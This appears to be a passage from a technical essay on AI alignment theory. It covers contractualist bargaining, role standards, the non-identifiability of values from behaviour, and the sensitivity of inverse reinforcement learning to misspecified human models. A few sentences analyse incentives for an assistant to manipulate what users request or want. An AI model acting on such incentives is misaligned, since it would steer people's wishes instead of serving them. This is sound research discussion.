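*Contractualism* is the view that people who value different things should act on the agreements they would reach under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply this view to AI systems in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They define a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties freely join because each expects to do better than under their best alternative. In the ideal case, the parties are rational and have perfect information and unlimited time to negotiate.

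One way to make this ideal exact is the *Nash bargaining solution*. Among the arrangements that leave nobody worse off, it selects the arrangement x with the largest product of gains:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Here Δu_i(x) is how much party i gains compared with having no agreement.

Maximising the product of people's benefits can give a different result from maximising the total. Levine, Chater and colleagues give an example in *Resource-rational contractualism*, a theory of human moral thinking that underlies the AI proposal. Ten tokens are worth $1 each to one person and $2 each to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree. An equal split produces the largest product, with $5 for the first person and $10 for the second.

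Now suppose the council must also consider a group of motorists who put a weight of 0.9 on access.

| Option | Residents' gain | Motorists' gain | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | −0.8 | 8.2 | 7.4 | Residents refuse |
| Park | 3.4 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 4.76 |

An agent that maximises the total builds the road, and one that looks for an agreement builds the park. The second agent also doesn't need a common scale for the two groups' gains. Doubling all the motorists' numbers doubles the product of the gains for every option, so the ranking stays the same, whereas it would increase the road's lead in the total.

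The result depends on which options the parties consider. If the motorists could compensate the residents with a payment worth 4.5 points to each side, the road would leave both groups 3.7 points better off. The product of their gains would be 13.69, and both groups would prefer the road with the payment to the park without one.

### Shortcuts to an agreement

The people affected by a decision can seldom all meet to discuss it, and working out the ideal agreement may take more information and computation than anyone has. Levine and colleagues therefore propose *resource-rational contractualism*, in which an agent approximates that agreement using methods that need less of both. The proposal extends resource-rational analysis to decisions that affect several parties. The agent can save effort on the process of reaching an agreement, by simulating a negotiation or reusing an earlier result,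 and on the content of the agreement, by settling many cases at once.

| What the agreement covers | People bargain | Agent simulates the bargain | Agent reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Residents and motorists meet about this strip of land | *Virtual bargaining*: predict what they would settle on | Copy what a similar neighbourhood agreed |
| How much each person's welfare counts | A public body negotiates the weights | *Implied valuation*: predict how much each person would think a plan values them | Apply weights from an earlier agreement |
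| A rule for many cases | A legislature debates a building code | *Universalisation*: imagine the results if everyone followed the rule | Apply an existing rule |

The meeting in the top left comes closest to the ideal. The existing rule in the bottom right takes the least effort and is the least accurate. To choose among the methods, the agent looks for the method m that maximises

E[product of the gains from x_m − C(m, x_m)]

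where x_m is the arrangement that the method leads to and C is its cost, including computation, storing rules and consulting people. A costly method is worthwhile if it improves the expected agreement by more than its extra cost. High stakes favour more effort because a bad agreement would lose more, and unusual cases favour it because existing rules are less likely to fit them.

The formula's result depends on the choice of units. Doubling the numbers on one party's scale doesn't change which arrangement is best, but it doubles the product and so can justify a method that uses more resources, even though nothing about the people has changed. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible version and leave measuring each method's resource use and accuracy to future work.

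### Testing the choice of method

Levine and colleagues tested language models on stories about breaking a rule when the person it protects can't be contacted. They developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his absent neighbour's property. In the hard stories, Hank would get at least $1 million for minor damage, such as replacing one flower with a plastic one. In the easy stories, he would get less than $20 for serious damage, such as ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains.

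The main test used 120 easy and 120 hard stories about AI assistants. In one hard story, a $1 million grant depends on a single data point in a restricted file belonging to a colleague who can't be reached. In the easy version, opening a file of confidential genetic data would save about 15 minutes' work on a footnote.

Four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) responded to each story under four prompts. The first prompt told the model to answer yes or no immediately, the second to apply the most obvious rules, and the third to simulate a negotiation among everyone involved. The fourth prompt let the model choose, but recommended rules for ordinary or low-stakes cases and negotiation for unusual cases with moderate or high stakes.

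All four prompts gave nearly perfect accuracy on the easy stories. On the hard ones, following rules produced short answers that were often wrong, while simulated negotiation was nearly always right but produced the longest answers. The prompt that offered a choice fell between these two in accuracy and length, and helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. Immediate answers were very short and reasonably accurate, though noticeably less accurate on the hard stories.

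These results show that a prompt can make a model spend more effort where a simple rule fails. They are weaker evidence that the model finds what people would agree to, because the researchers set the correct answers by mutual benefit, and the negotiation prompt told the models to use that same standard. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard story and keep it in every easy one. A model that broke the rule whenever the gain was large and the harm small would have answered correctly in every story.

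The stories could also reveal the absent person's values. In one, an assistant can rescue a project by searching the private email archive of Chloe, an absent team member who is described as wanting the project to succeed. DeepSeek R1 refused to search the archive when prompted to answer immediately or to follow rules, and agreed under the other two prompts. A real assistant would have to estimate how much Chloe cares about her privacy, and the experiment does not measure how well models do that.

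### Standards for a role

More computation and better evidence would help an agent estimate a utility function, but some researchers doubt that agents should be estimating one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that utility functions represent human values poorly.

One reason is that a standard utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, while people may be unable to rank some pairs when their values lack a common measure. Suppose a resident can say only that access deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.7. The road is then worth anything from −0.8 to 4.6 and the park from 2.2 to 3.4. The park beats empty land at every weight, but the resident has no settled preference between the park and the road. An agent that picks 0.6 to get a single answer builds the road, acting on a preference the resident doesn't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues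 suggest representations that leave such pairs unranked, including utilities that take a range of values.

Another reason is that people care about how things happen. A reward function that scores only the present state gives a park the same score whether the council built it with residents' consent or without asking them. Designers can fix this by making the reward depend on earlier events as well, so the objection applies more to simple reward functions than to utility in general.

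Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that preferences come from values and reasons, and change as people learn. Expected utility theory explains how to satisfy preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. If the residents wanted the park mainly to keep poorer families from moving nearby, the theory would give the agent no reason to object.

Letting the reward function vary with each request can give an assistant a reason to influence what users ask for. Suppose it earns R(s, c) for reaching state s when the request is c, and maximises the sum over time. If it usually earns three points for a road plan and one for a park plan, it gains by persuading the council to ask for roads. The proposed remedy is to leave outcomes under different requests unranked, so that the assistant does its best on each request but has no preference about which one it gets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge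 that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

On this view, the alternative target is a set of standards for the system's social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and systems in other roles would follow other standards. The standards for a council's planning software might include consulting those affected, explaining its assumptions and not favouring motorists because they are easier to survey.

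Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, and they present their case as a research agenda, not as decisive proof. Role standards also leave much undecided. They could rule out building without consultation, but a planner that met every standard might still have to choose between a road and a park when both groups would accept either. It would then need to estimate how much each group values each option.

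### Keeping norms and values together

Norms that once suited people may stop suiting them. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose the concept of *value-norm equilibrium* for groups of people and organisations with software agents acting for them. A group is in equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values, so that members can follow both. A vaccination rule that stays in force after the pandemic ends breaks this alignment, as does a mask rule that most passengers ignore.

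The group can restore the alignment through *norm revision*, in which the organisation changes its norms, or *value reflection*, in which members reconsider their priorities or notice ones they were unaware of. Ajmeri and colleagues expect tipping points where changes in values force a change in norms, and others where a successful norm lastingly changes people's values. Norms lose relevance or trust if they change too slowly, and people find it hard to coordinate when norms change too fast.

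This is a proposal with six open research problems and no experiments. The first is that researchers cannot measure how far apart norms and values are, because they have no common way to represent the two. High compliance with a norm is not a reliable measure, because people may follow it out of fear of punishment.

Equilibrium is also a doubtful goal by itself, since a group can reach it by changing either what it does or what people value. A council could end a conflict over road noise by moving the road or by persuading residents to stop minding. Ajmeri and colleagues want value reflection to respect autonomy and pluralism, and note that some disobedience may be desirable, but their definition does not distinguish a fair equilibrium from an unfair one.

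### Agreements that nobody made

Critics can object that an agent must still estimate people's values to predict what they would agree to. The agent that puts the access weight at 0.7 expects the residents to gain 4.6 from the road, so they consent in its simulated negotiation. Levine and colleagues can reply that an uncertain agent should consult real people whenever the information is worth the effort of getting it. But an agent with a misspecified model may not be uncertain about which option is best. The motorway software, for example, rates the road highest at every weight it permits. An agent that uses it therefore expects no benefit from asking, builds the road and loses 4.2.

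A fixed duty to ask would have prevented that loss, although the delay would have taken away one point. Norms therefore protect people best from a misspecified model when the agent cannot waive them on its own judgement. But a fixed duty also wastes half a point whenever the agent was right, and it rules out sensible exceptions. Levine and colleagues describe a town with a 10 pm noise limit and a New Year's Eve party to which every neighbour has agreed. They want an agent to see that the limit serves no purpose that night. It is still unclear how an agent could tell a real exception like this from a mistake in its own model.

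An agent can also misread a norm. A sign reading "emergency vehicles only" might allow an ordinary car carrying medical staff but not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend. Levine and colleagues want agents to interpret rules by the agreement behind them, which requires further assumptions about what people wanted. The council might take "those affected" to mean the motorists at the junction, who have an average access weight of 0.65, value the road at 3.7 and would approve it. People can misjudge their own group's norms too, for instance by overestimating how many neighbours support them.

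Even a norm that everyone understands and accepts may be unjust, because bargaining favours those who lose less if there is no deal. Suppose two people are dividing ten points, and if they don't agree, one gets four and the other gets nothing. The Nash solution gives seven to the first and three to the second. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest basing the theory on impartial deliberation instead. For example, the two people could choose a division without knowing which of them would get four points if they didn't agree. This might produce a fairer division, but the person with the advantage may refuse it in practice, so the agent would need some other reason to impose it.

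Some of those affected cannot take part in an agreement. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory does not easily explain people's moral judgements about future generations and animals. He is criticising the theory as an account of human moral thinking, but a planning agent faces the same difficulty. Children who will live beside the road in thirty years can neither refuse it nor offer anything in return. Levine and colleagues suggest that AI systems could each represent one party in a debate, and that a human committee could accept or reject the result. A representative for the children would have to estimate the values of people who do not yet exist, which is harder than estimating those of the present residents. Someone would also have to decide which absent parties get a representative, and the theory includes no procedure for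 that.

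## Whether values can be told apart from mistakes

An agent that infers values from behaviour faces two difficulties. First, the same behaviour can fit very different values, depending on what the agent assumes about people's mistakes, and a short proof shows that behaviour alone cannot settle what people value. Second, the agent's assumptions will be at least slightly wrong, and researchers still dispute how large an error about what people want can result from a small error about how they choose.

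### Three explanations of one vote

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function paired with a behavioural model that turns that function into a policy. Several such pairs fit a resident who always votes for the park over the road and the empty land.

| How the resident chooses | Value of park, nothing, road | Vote | Best option for the resident |
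|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 3.4, 0, −0.8 | Park | Park |
| Picks the worst option | −3.4, 0, 0.8 | Park | Road |
| Votes for the park regardless | 0, 0, 0 | Park | All are equal |

Seeing how a person votes on other questions would not help an observer tell their values from their mistakes. An observer could reverse all of the person's values and also assume that the person always does the opposite of what the reversed values recommend. That observer would predict the same behaviour in every situation as one who assumes that the person acts on their original values.

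Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in any situation. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, some behavioural model connects the two. One such model returns the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Other ambiguities are less serious. Doubling all of someone's values does not change which plan is best, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments would narrow down the rest. More observation does not resolve the ambiguity for an agent that assumes nothing about people's mistakes. Whatever policy it follows, its planning loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

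The choice of pair also affects what counts as manipulation. When people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, an observer that assumes buyers are rational concludes that they wanted it, while one that assumes the advertisement overrode their judgement concludes that their wants have not changed. Both observers predict the purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an agent may expect to gain from pushing people toward wants that are easy to satisfy, even if it thinks these would probably not be their real wants.

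### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a person's values and their way of choosing, by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Two minus signs turn a program for someone's true pair into a program for the reversed pair. One reverses the values, and the other makes the person choose the lowest-valued option instead of the highest. The two programs are almost the same length, so a preference for short programs gives little reason to choose between them.

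Empty explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. Any program for a pair of behavioural model and reward function contains everything needed to compute the person's behaviour, since applying the model to the reward function produces it. A description of the behaviour alone is therefore hardly longer than the shortest pair that fits it. A few more lines turn that description into a complete pair, for example one in which the person values nothing and just behaves this way, or one in which the person gains a point for every action actually taken, so that the smoker who wishes to quit wants every cigarette.

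A realistic account is probably longer, because it includes facts that the behaviour does not determine. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account must separate the number's effect from how much people like the product. It must do this for both wine and chocolate, since the effect seems stronger for chocolate.

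Armstrong and Mindermann argue only qualitatively that the realistic pair is longer. A proof would require a definition of "realistic", and they think such a definition would probably solve the original problem. Their results also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true pair has the shortest possible description. But they do show that the preference for simplicity still fails when it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

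### Assumptions that break the tie

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which values are likely. But the agreement is limited, since Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Even the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values.

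Assuming that people are rational rules out the possibility that the resident always picks the worst option, but not that the smoker wants every cigarette. A useful assumption has to allow for mistakes but limit them, as inverse planning did by listing temptations, false beliefs and search budgets. Resource-rational analysis might supply another such assumption, if many biases are good uses of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also require people's goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they think is certainly false.

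In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) make the modest assumption that people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. They prove that an observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality will then infer a reward function with the right best policies, even if people's mistakes follow some other pattern. The same is not true of an observer that assumes perfect choice. The condition rules out the anti-rational resident, who never takes the best action, but it is false of the smoker, whose most frequent action is a mistake. The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the observer watched people act.

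Other researchers have tried to learn the pattern of mistakes from data. Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method, then under anonymous review, that starts with a Boltzmann-rational model of behaviour and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational person. They think the method is promising, but it assumes that people are close to Boltzmann-rational.

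Knowing how a person reached a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds strong cards in a poker game against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and believe from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are opposites in this game. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether she estimates her chances from her cards or from Bob's manner. But it is hard to know what each part of the procedure represents in a human brain.

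### Small changes in behaviour

Suppose the observer has chosen a behavioural model that is nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how wrong the inferred values can be. People have a true reward function R\* and behave according to a true model g, so the observer sees the policy g(R\*). The observer assumes a model f and infers a reward function R_h that explains this policy:

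f(R_h) = g(R\*)

If f differs from g, the observer's model is misspecified. The model is *ε-robust* to this misspecification if every R_h that satisfies the equation lies within a distance ε of R\*. Skalse and Abate also require that f meet the same standard when it is correct and be able to produce any behaviour the observer might see.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by removing the parts of each that never affect how policies rank, scaling the rest to a length of 1, and taking half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 when the two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite order. Every reward function that ranks some policies above others is exactly 0.5 away from one that ranks all policies equally. Subtracting one original reward function from the other would be a poor measure, because doubling every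 value changes the numbers greatly without changing any preference, and values as close as 0.01 and −0.01 can represent opposite preferences.

In the strip-of-land example, the agent that puts the access weight at 0.7 is 0.78 away from the residents' values, farther than if it had assumed they were indifferent. An agent that puts the weight at 0.55 is 0.44 away but still builds the park. A large distance means that the agent would choose badly between some policies, but not necessarily between the ones it faces.

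Theorem 3 of the 2024 paper applies to every continuous behavioural model, meaning one in which slightly different values lead to slightly different behaviour. Boltzmann rationality is one such model. However small the difference between actual and predicted behaviour is required to be, the inferred reward function can still be at any distance up to 1 from the true one.

For example, suppose residents choose between the park and the road with β = 1. If they value the park 0.01 points more, 50.25% of their votes go to the park, and if they value the road 0.01 points more, 49.75% do. These opposite preferences change the park's share of the vote by only half a percentage point, so a slight habit of ticking the top box on the ballot could lead the observer to the wrong conclusion about which one residents prefer.

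The residents lose only 0.01 points from this mistake if they really are almost indifferent. But their votes would be just as close if they valued the park 5 points more and chose almost at random, with β = 0.002, and then they would lose 5 points. The theorem still applies if we exclude reward functions with very small values, because adding 100 to the value of every option makes all the numbers large without affecting any choice.

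### Wrong discount rates and wrong expectations

A person who multiplies the value of a reward by 0.7 for each year of delay will take 5 points now over 8 points in two years. The choice is right by the person's own standard, because the later reward is worth only 0.7² × 8 = 3.92 points today. An observer who assumes a multiplier of 0.9 will infer that the later reward is worth at most 5/0.9², or about 6.2 points, when it arrives. If the observer then has to choose between that reward and another worth 7 points, both arriving in two years, the observer will pick the one worth 7, and the person will lose a point.

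More data makes this error worse. By varying the amount offered today, the observer could learn that the person switches at exactly 3.92. It would then estimate the later good's value at 3.92/0.9², or about 4.8, which is further from the truth than its earlier upper limit.

Here a smaller error about the discount rate would give a smaller error about values. An observer that assumed 0.69 would put the good at 8.2. But Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 4 that this is not guaranteed in general. If an observer's discount rate is wrong by any amount, and actions have some effect on what happens next, the observer cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, so its estimate may be no closer to the true values than an estimate of complete indifference would be. The theorem holds for any behavioural model that is unaffected by *potential shaping*, which adds reward at one step and subtracts an amount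 of equal discounted value at the next. Perfect choice and Boltzmann rationality both have this property.

The trouble comes from large rewards that nearly cancel. Suppose residents discount at 0.89 and act as if a festival were worth 10 points to them overall. An observer that assumes 0.9 can explain this in many ways:

| Value this year | Value next year | Total at 0.9 | Total at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
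| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 910 | −1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| 9,010 | −10,000 | 10 | 110 |

The observer cannot determine from the residents' choices which explanation is right, because every explanation is worth 10 at the rate the observer assumes. At the residents' own rate, the explanations differ in worth, and with large enough numbers the difference could outweigh everything else the residents care about. An observer that assumed the correct rate would also find many explanations, but it could safely choose any of them, because all would be worth 10 at the residents' own rate.

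Theorem 5 gives the same result for an observer that is wrong about what people expect their actions to do. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with someone walking on a grid where the floor may be slippery, so that a step to the right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One walker gains 1 point for any move to the right. Another loses 1 point for moving straight right and gains 2 for moving diagonally right. For both, moves to the left have the opposite values. On the slippery floor, a step to the right is worth an average of 1 point to both walkers, so they behave identically. On a firm floor, where no step goes diagonally, the first wants to go right and the second wants to go left. An observer that is wrong about which floor the walker expects can therefore infer the opposite of what the walker wants.

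Few people value a festival at 9,010 points this year and −10,000 the next, and an observer could exclude such values from the start. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. Their earlier paper gives the extreme case of people who care about only a single step from one state to another. The discount rate then doesn't affect which policy is best, so a wrong rate doesn't harm the choice of policy. But the designer would have to be sure that people's true values belong to the restricted set.

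### Why a wrong β can be harmless

An observer can be wrong about β and still rank every policy correctly, because only the product of β and value affects behaviour under the Boltzmann rule. Suppose residents with β = 0.2 choose among the park, the empty land and the road, which they value at 3.4, 0 and −0.8. An observer that assumes β = 1 would infer values of 0.68, 0 and −0.16 from the same choices. Each is a fifth of the true value, so the ranking is unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that still lets the observer rank all policies correctly.

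In an earlier example, though, a wrong β led the agent to build a bus lane that the residents did not want. That agent required the weights on access and quiet to add up to 1, so it could not shrink both and instead set the access weight too high. If it lets the weights take any size and sees votes on all three options, it infers 0.08 for access and 0.12 for quiet, which are in the right proportion. It then values the bus lane at 6 × 0.08 − 5 × 0.12 = −0.12 and rejects it. Restricting the reward functions an observer considers can therefore create a harmful misspecification as well as prevent one.

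The tolerance for a wrong β is also limited to the values of one person, or of a group with the same β. Suppose the agent adds the residents' values to those of the motorists, who value the road at 8.2 and the park at 1.4. The true totals are 7.4 for the road and 4.8 for the park. If the residents have β = 1 and the motorists β = 0.2, an agent that assumes β = 1 for everyone infers the residents' values correctly but the motorists' values at a fifth of their true size. Its totals are then 0.84 for the road and 3.68 for the park. The agent ranks the options correctly for each group but incorrectly for both together, because it mistakes the motorists' unreliable choices for weak preferences.

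Skalse and Abate's framework mainly describes what an observer concludes from unlimited data. With limited data, a wrong β still distorts the observer's confidence, as it did when the agent that considered access weights of 0.4 and 0.7 saw a single vote for the road. If the true weight is 0.4, more votes will correct the agent's belief about the weight. After ten votes for the park, five for the road and five for neither, the agent that assumes β = 1 is more than 99.9% sure of 0.4, while with the right β it would be 93% sure. Because it is still overconfident, it might stop asking too soon when a decision is close.

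### When the error stays in proportion

Hong and colleagues measure errors differently and are more optimistic. In their setting, people have true reward parameters θ\*, and an observer estimates them by finding the parameters θ̃ that make the observed choices most likely under its model of behaviour. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error as the KL divergence between people's actual choice probabilities and those the model predicts from θ\*, averaged over the situations people encounter.

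Hong and colleagues start with a negative result for tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as steering. For any data set and any assumed model, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data. The observer still gets this person's values badly wrong, with a squared error in the parameters of more than half the largest possible. The construction raises the person's action probabilities only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to differ from a model in this way.

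To exclude such cases, they assume that both the actual and the predicted choice probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that as the observer moves away from the parameters that fit best, the fit gets worse by at least (c/2) × distance², for some positive number c. They then prove that

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

For large samples, the assumed model at the true parameters fits the data worse than the true model by exactly the KL divergence. No parameters can make the assumed model fit better than the true model, so its best fit improves on its fit at the true parameters by at most the KL divergence. Under strong log-concavity, if the best-fitting parameters are a distance d from the true ones, they must fit better by at least (c/2)d², which gives the bound.

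The squared error therefore grows at most linearly with the error in the behavioural model, so halving the bound on the unsquared error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular mistakes. If people discount at γ\* and the observer assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)) × |γ̃ − γ\*|

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. For the person who chose between 5 points now and 8 later, with rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the limit is about 213. At β = 1 the actual divergence for that choice is only 0.74. The formula shows that the divergence must vanish as the observer's rate approaches the true one, but it gives a poor estimate of its size.

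Experiments in simulated grids support the claim that better models of behaviour lead to better estimates of values. A walker could stop at a safe waypoint worth 1 point or try to reach a more distant goal worth 3. Some walkers underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, and others discounted the future too heavily. The observer's error about the value of the goal rose without sudden jumps as its model diverged further from the walker's actual behaviour.

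Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft to a landing pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The observer inferred from this behaviour where they wanted to land, and its error fell as its behavioural model came closer to the trained policy.

In each of these experiments the observer had to infer a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. It therefore could not invent large rewards that cancel each other out, as the observer of the festival could. This makes the experiments weak evidence about agents that must learn how people value many things at different times.

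### The dispute over the conditions

Skalse and Abate criticise the conditions behind the linear bound. The bound uses the plain distance between parameters, which can be small when preferences are opposite and large when they are the same. They also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which strong log-concavity fails. In a small grid, going up is the best move when a reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. As the parameter increases, the move becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, which the condition rules out. They report that many natural biases still satisfy the condition in their experiments, but warn that relying on the bound when the condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

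Even where the condition holds, c can be so small that the bound is useless. In the earlier vote between the road and the park, the residents had β = 0.2 and the observer assumed β = 1. The KL divergence was about 0.67, and the observer inferred an access weight of 0.55 instead of 0.4, a squared error of 0.023. If the weight can be anywhere from 0 to 1, c is only about 0.0011, because the Boltzmann model predicts nearly the same votes for all very low weights. The bound on the squared error is then about 1,200, although the squared error can't exceed 1.

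The most important disagreement is about whether only one reward function fits the data best. Hong and colleagues assume so, because they treat ambiguity as a separate problem from misspecification. Skalse and Abate reply that the assumption fails in most real cases. This disagreement explains why the two groups reach such different conclusions about a slightly wrong discount rate. In the festival example, many reward functions fit equally well at the assumed rate, and the large errors came from choosing among them.

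Skalse and Abate's standard is strict because a single pair of reward functions, however strange, is enough for a behavioural model to fail it. They suggest asking instead whether the inferred values are probably close to the true ones, given the prior probability of different values. An observer with good reason to expect small, simple reward functions may do much better than their theorems guarantee. But behaviour alone cannot justify that expectation, which is another assumption about people.

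Errors in inferred values that grow in proportion to errors in the behavioural model can also be large if that model is far from the truth. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares observers that know which kind of irrationality a simulated person has with observers that always assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. In randomly generated problems and a driving task, the wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward without noticing one further away. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward cannot be worth much less than the distant one, although the person never compared them.

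### Options the person never considered

An observer can have the right behavioural model and the right β and still be wrong about which options a person considered. Suppose a resident gives access and quiet equal weight, and so values the road at 1 and the park at 3. A leaflet mentions only the road and the empty land, and the resident chooses the road. If the observer assumes that the resident also considered the park and chose the best option, it infers an access weight above 0.59. If it then builds the road instead of the park, the resident loses 2 points.

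*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

The experiment simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava, and robots that inferred the people's values from those routes. The table shows the average reward a robot lost by having the wrong list of options rather than the right one. Each figure comes from 24 runs.

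| Robot's list compared with the person's | Best option on both lists | Best option only on the robot's list |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0.04 | Impossible |
| Longer | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | −0.001 | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every case, so the wrong list usually did not change what the robot did. When the best option was on both lists, the average effect was also close to zero. Freedman and colleagues prove that gains and losses cancel exactly if the person would choose the same option from either list and the two lists are as likely to be swapped as not. In the simulations, robots tended to be overconfident about the person's values when their lists were too short and underconfident when their lists were too long.

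The largest average loss occurred when the lists partly overlapped and the person did not have the best option. In that case, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. In one run, the person could choose only between two long routes through lava and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava. The robot concluded that the person wanted long routes and as much lava as possible, the opposite of the truth. The worst loss of this type was 24.7, about twelve times the average.

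Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options when its designers are unsure what people considered, since this makes the worst case less likely. A long list can still mislead the robot, as in the peanut example. In another test, simulated people considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they had also considered stopping elsewhere. That one extra route led the robot to lose 0.67 points. Freedman and colleagues also propose that the robot check its list with the person when a choice looks unrealistic. Asking the resident whether the park had been an option would have removed the reason to infer a high weight on access.

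## Whether experience corrects a wrong model of values

An agent with a wrong model of what people value can keep observing them after it acts. Bayesian updating will lead it to the truth if its model includes the true values as a possibility and the evidence is informative enough. If the model is misspecified, more evidence only makes the agent more confident in the false hypothesis that best fits the evidence. The agent's own plans may also produce the evidence that sustains this error.

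### Where belief settles

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that a Bayesian learner whose model excludes the truth ends up believing in whichever possibilities have the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Hong and colleagues used this divergence to measure the error in a behavioural model, and here it measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the data:

KL(Q‖Q_θ) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/q_θ(y))

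The sum runs over all observations y, q(y) is the true probability of y, and q_θ(y) is its probability under hypothesis θ. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) explain in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that the probability the learner gives to worse-fitting hypotheses shrinks exponentially as data accumulate.

The agent with the motorway authority's software shows how fast this can happen. Its survey answers centre on the true access weight of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, but the software allows only weights from 0.6 to 1. The divergence of a weight w is then (w − 0.4)²/0.18, which is 0.22 for a weight of 0.6 and 0.50 for a weight of 0.7. Ten answers typically multiply the agent's odds of 0.6 against 0.7 by about 16, and fifty multiply them by about a million.

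If two wrong hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, an agent's beliefs may never settle. In Berk's example, a learner thinks a fair coin's chance of heads is either 25% or 75%. Suppose the software allowed only access weights of 0.2 and 0.6, which are equally far from 0.4. The evidence favours neither, but random runs of answers push the agent back and forth. After a hundred answers, an agent that began undecided has about a 73% chance of being more than 99% sure of one of the two weights. It would choose the park when it believed the weight was 0.2 and the road when it believed the weight was 0.6, and over the years it would never stop switching between them.

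An agent would not foresee that experience will fail to correct its model of someone's values. A theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob shows that a Bayesian learner always expects its beliefs to converge. But the learner calculates that expectation with its own model, which may be wrong, so its confidence that experience will correct the model is not evidence that this will happen.

### When the agent's plans produce the data

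Berk's theorem assumes that the data arrive regardless of what the learner does. A council sees how people use what it has built and never sees how they would have used what it didn't build. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the theory to agents whose actions affect what they observe. Suppose the agent takes action a in a share σ(a) of cases. The hypotheses that fit its experience best are those that minimise the average divergence

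K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(a) × KL(Q(·|a)‖Q_θ(·|a))

where the sum runs over the actions, and Q(·|a) and Q_θ(·|a) are the true and the hypothesised probabilities of what follows action a. A pattern of behaviour σ is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if some belief meets two conditions:

- every action in the pattern is the best one, given the belief
- the belief gives probability only to hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ)

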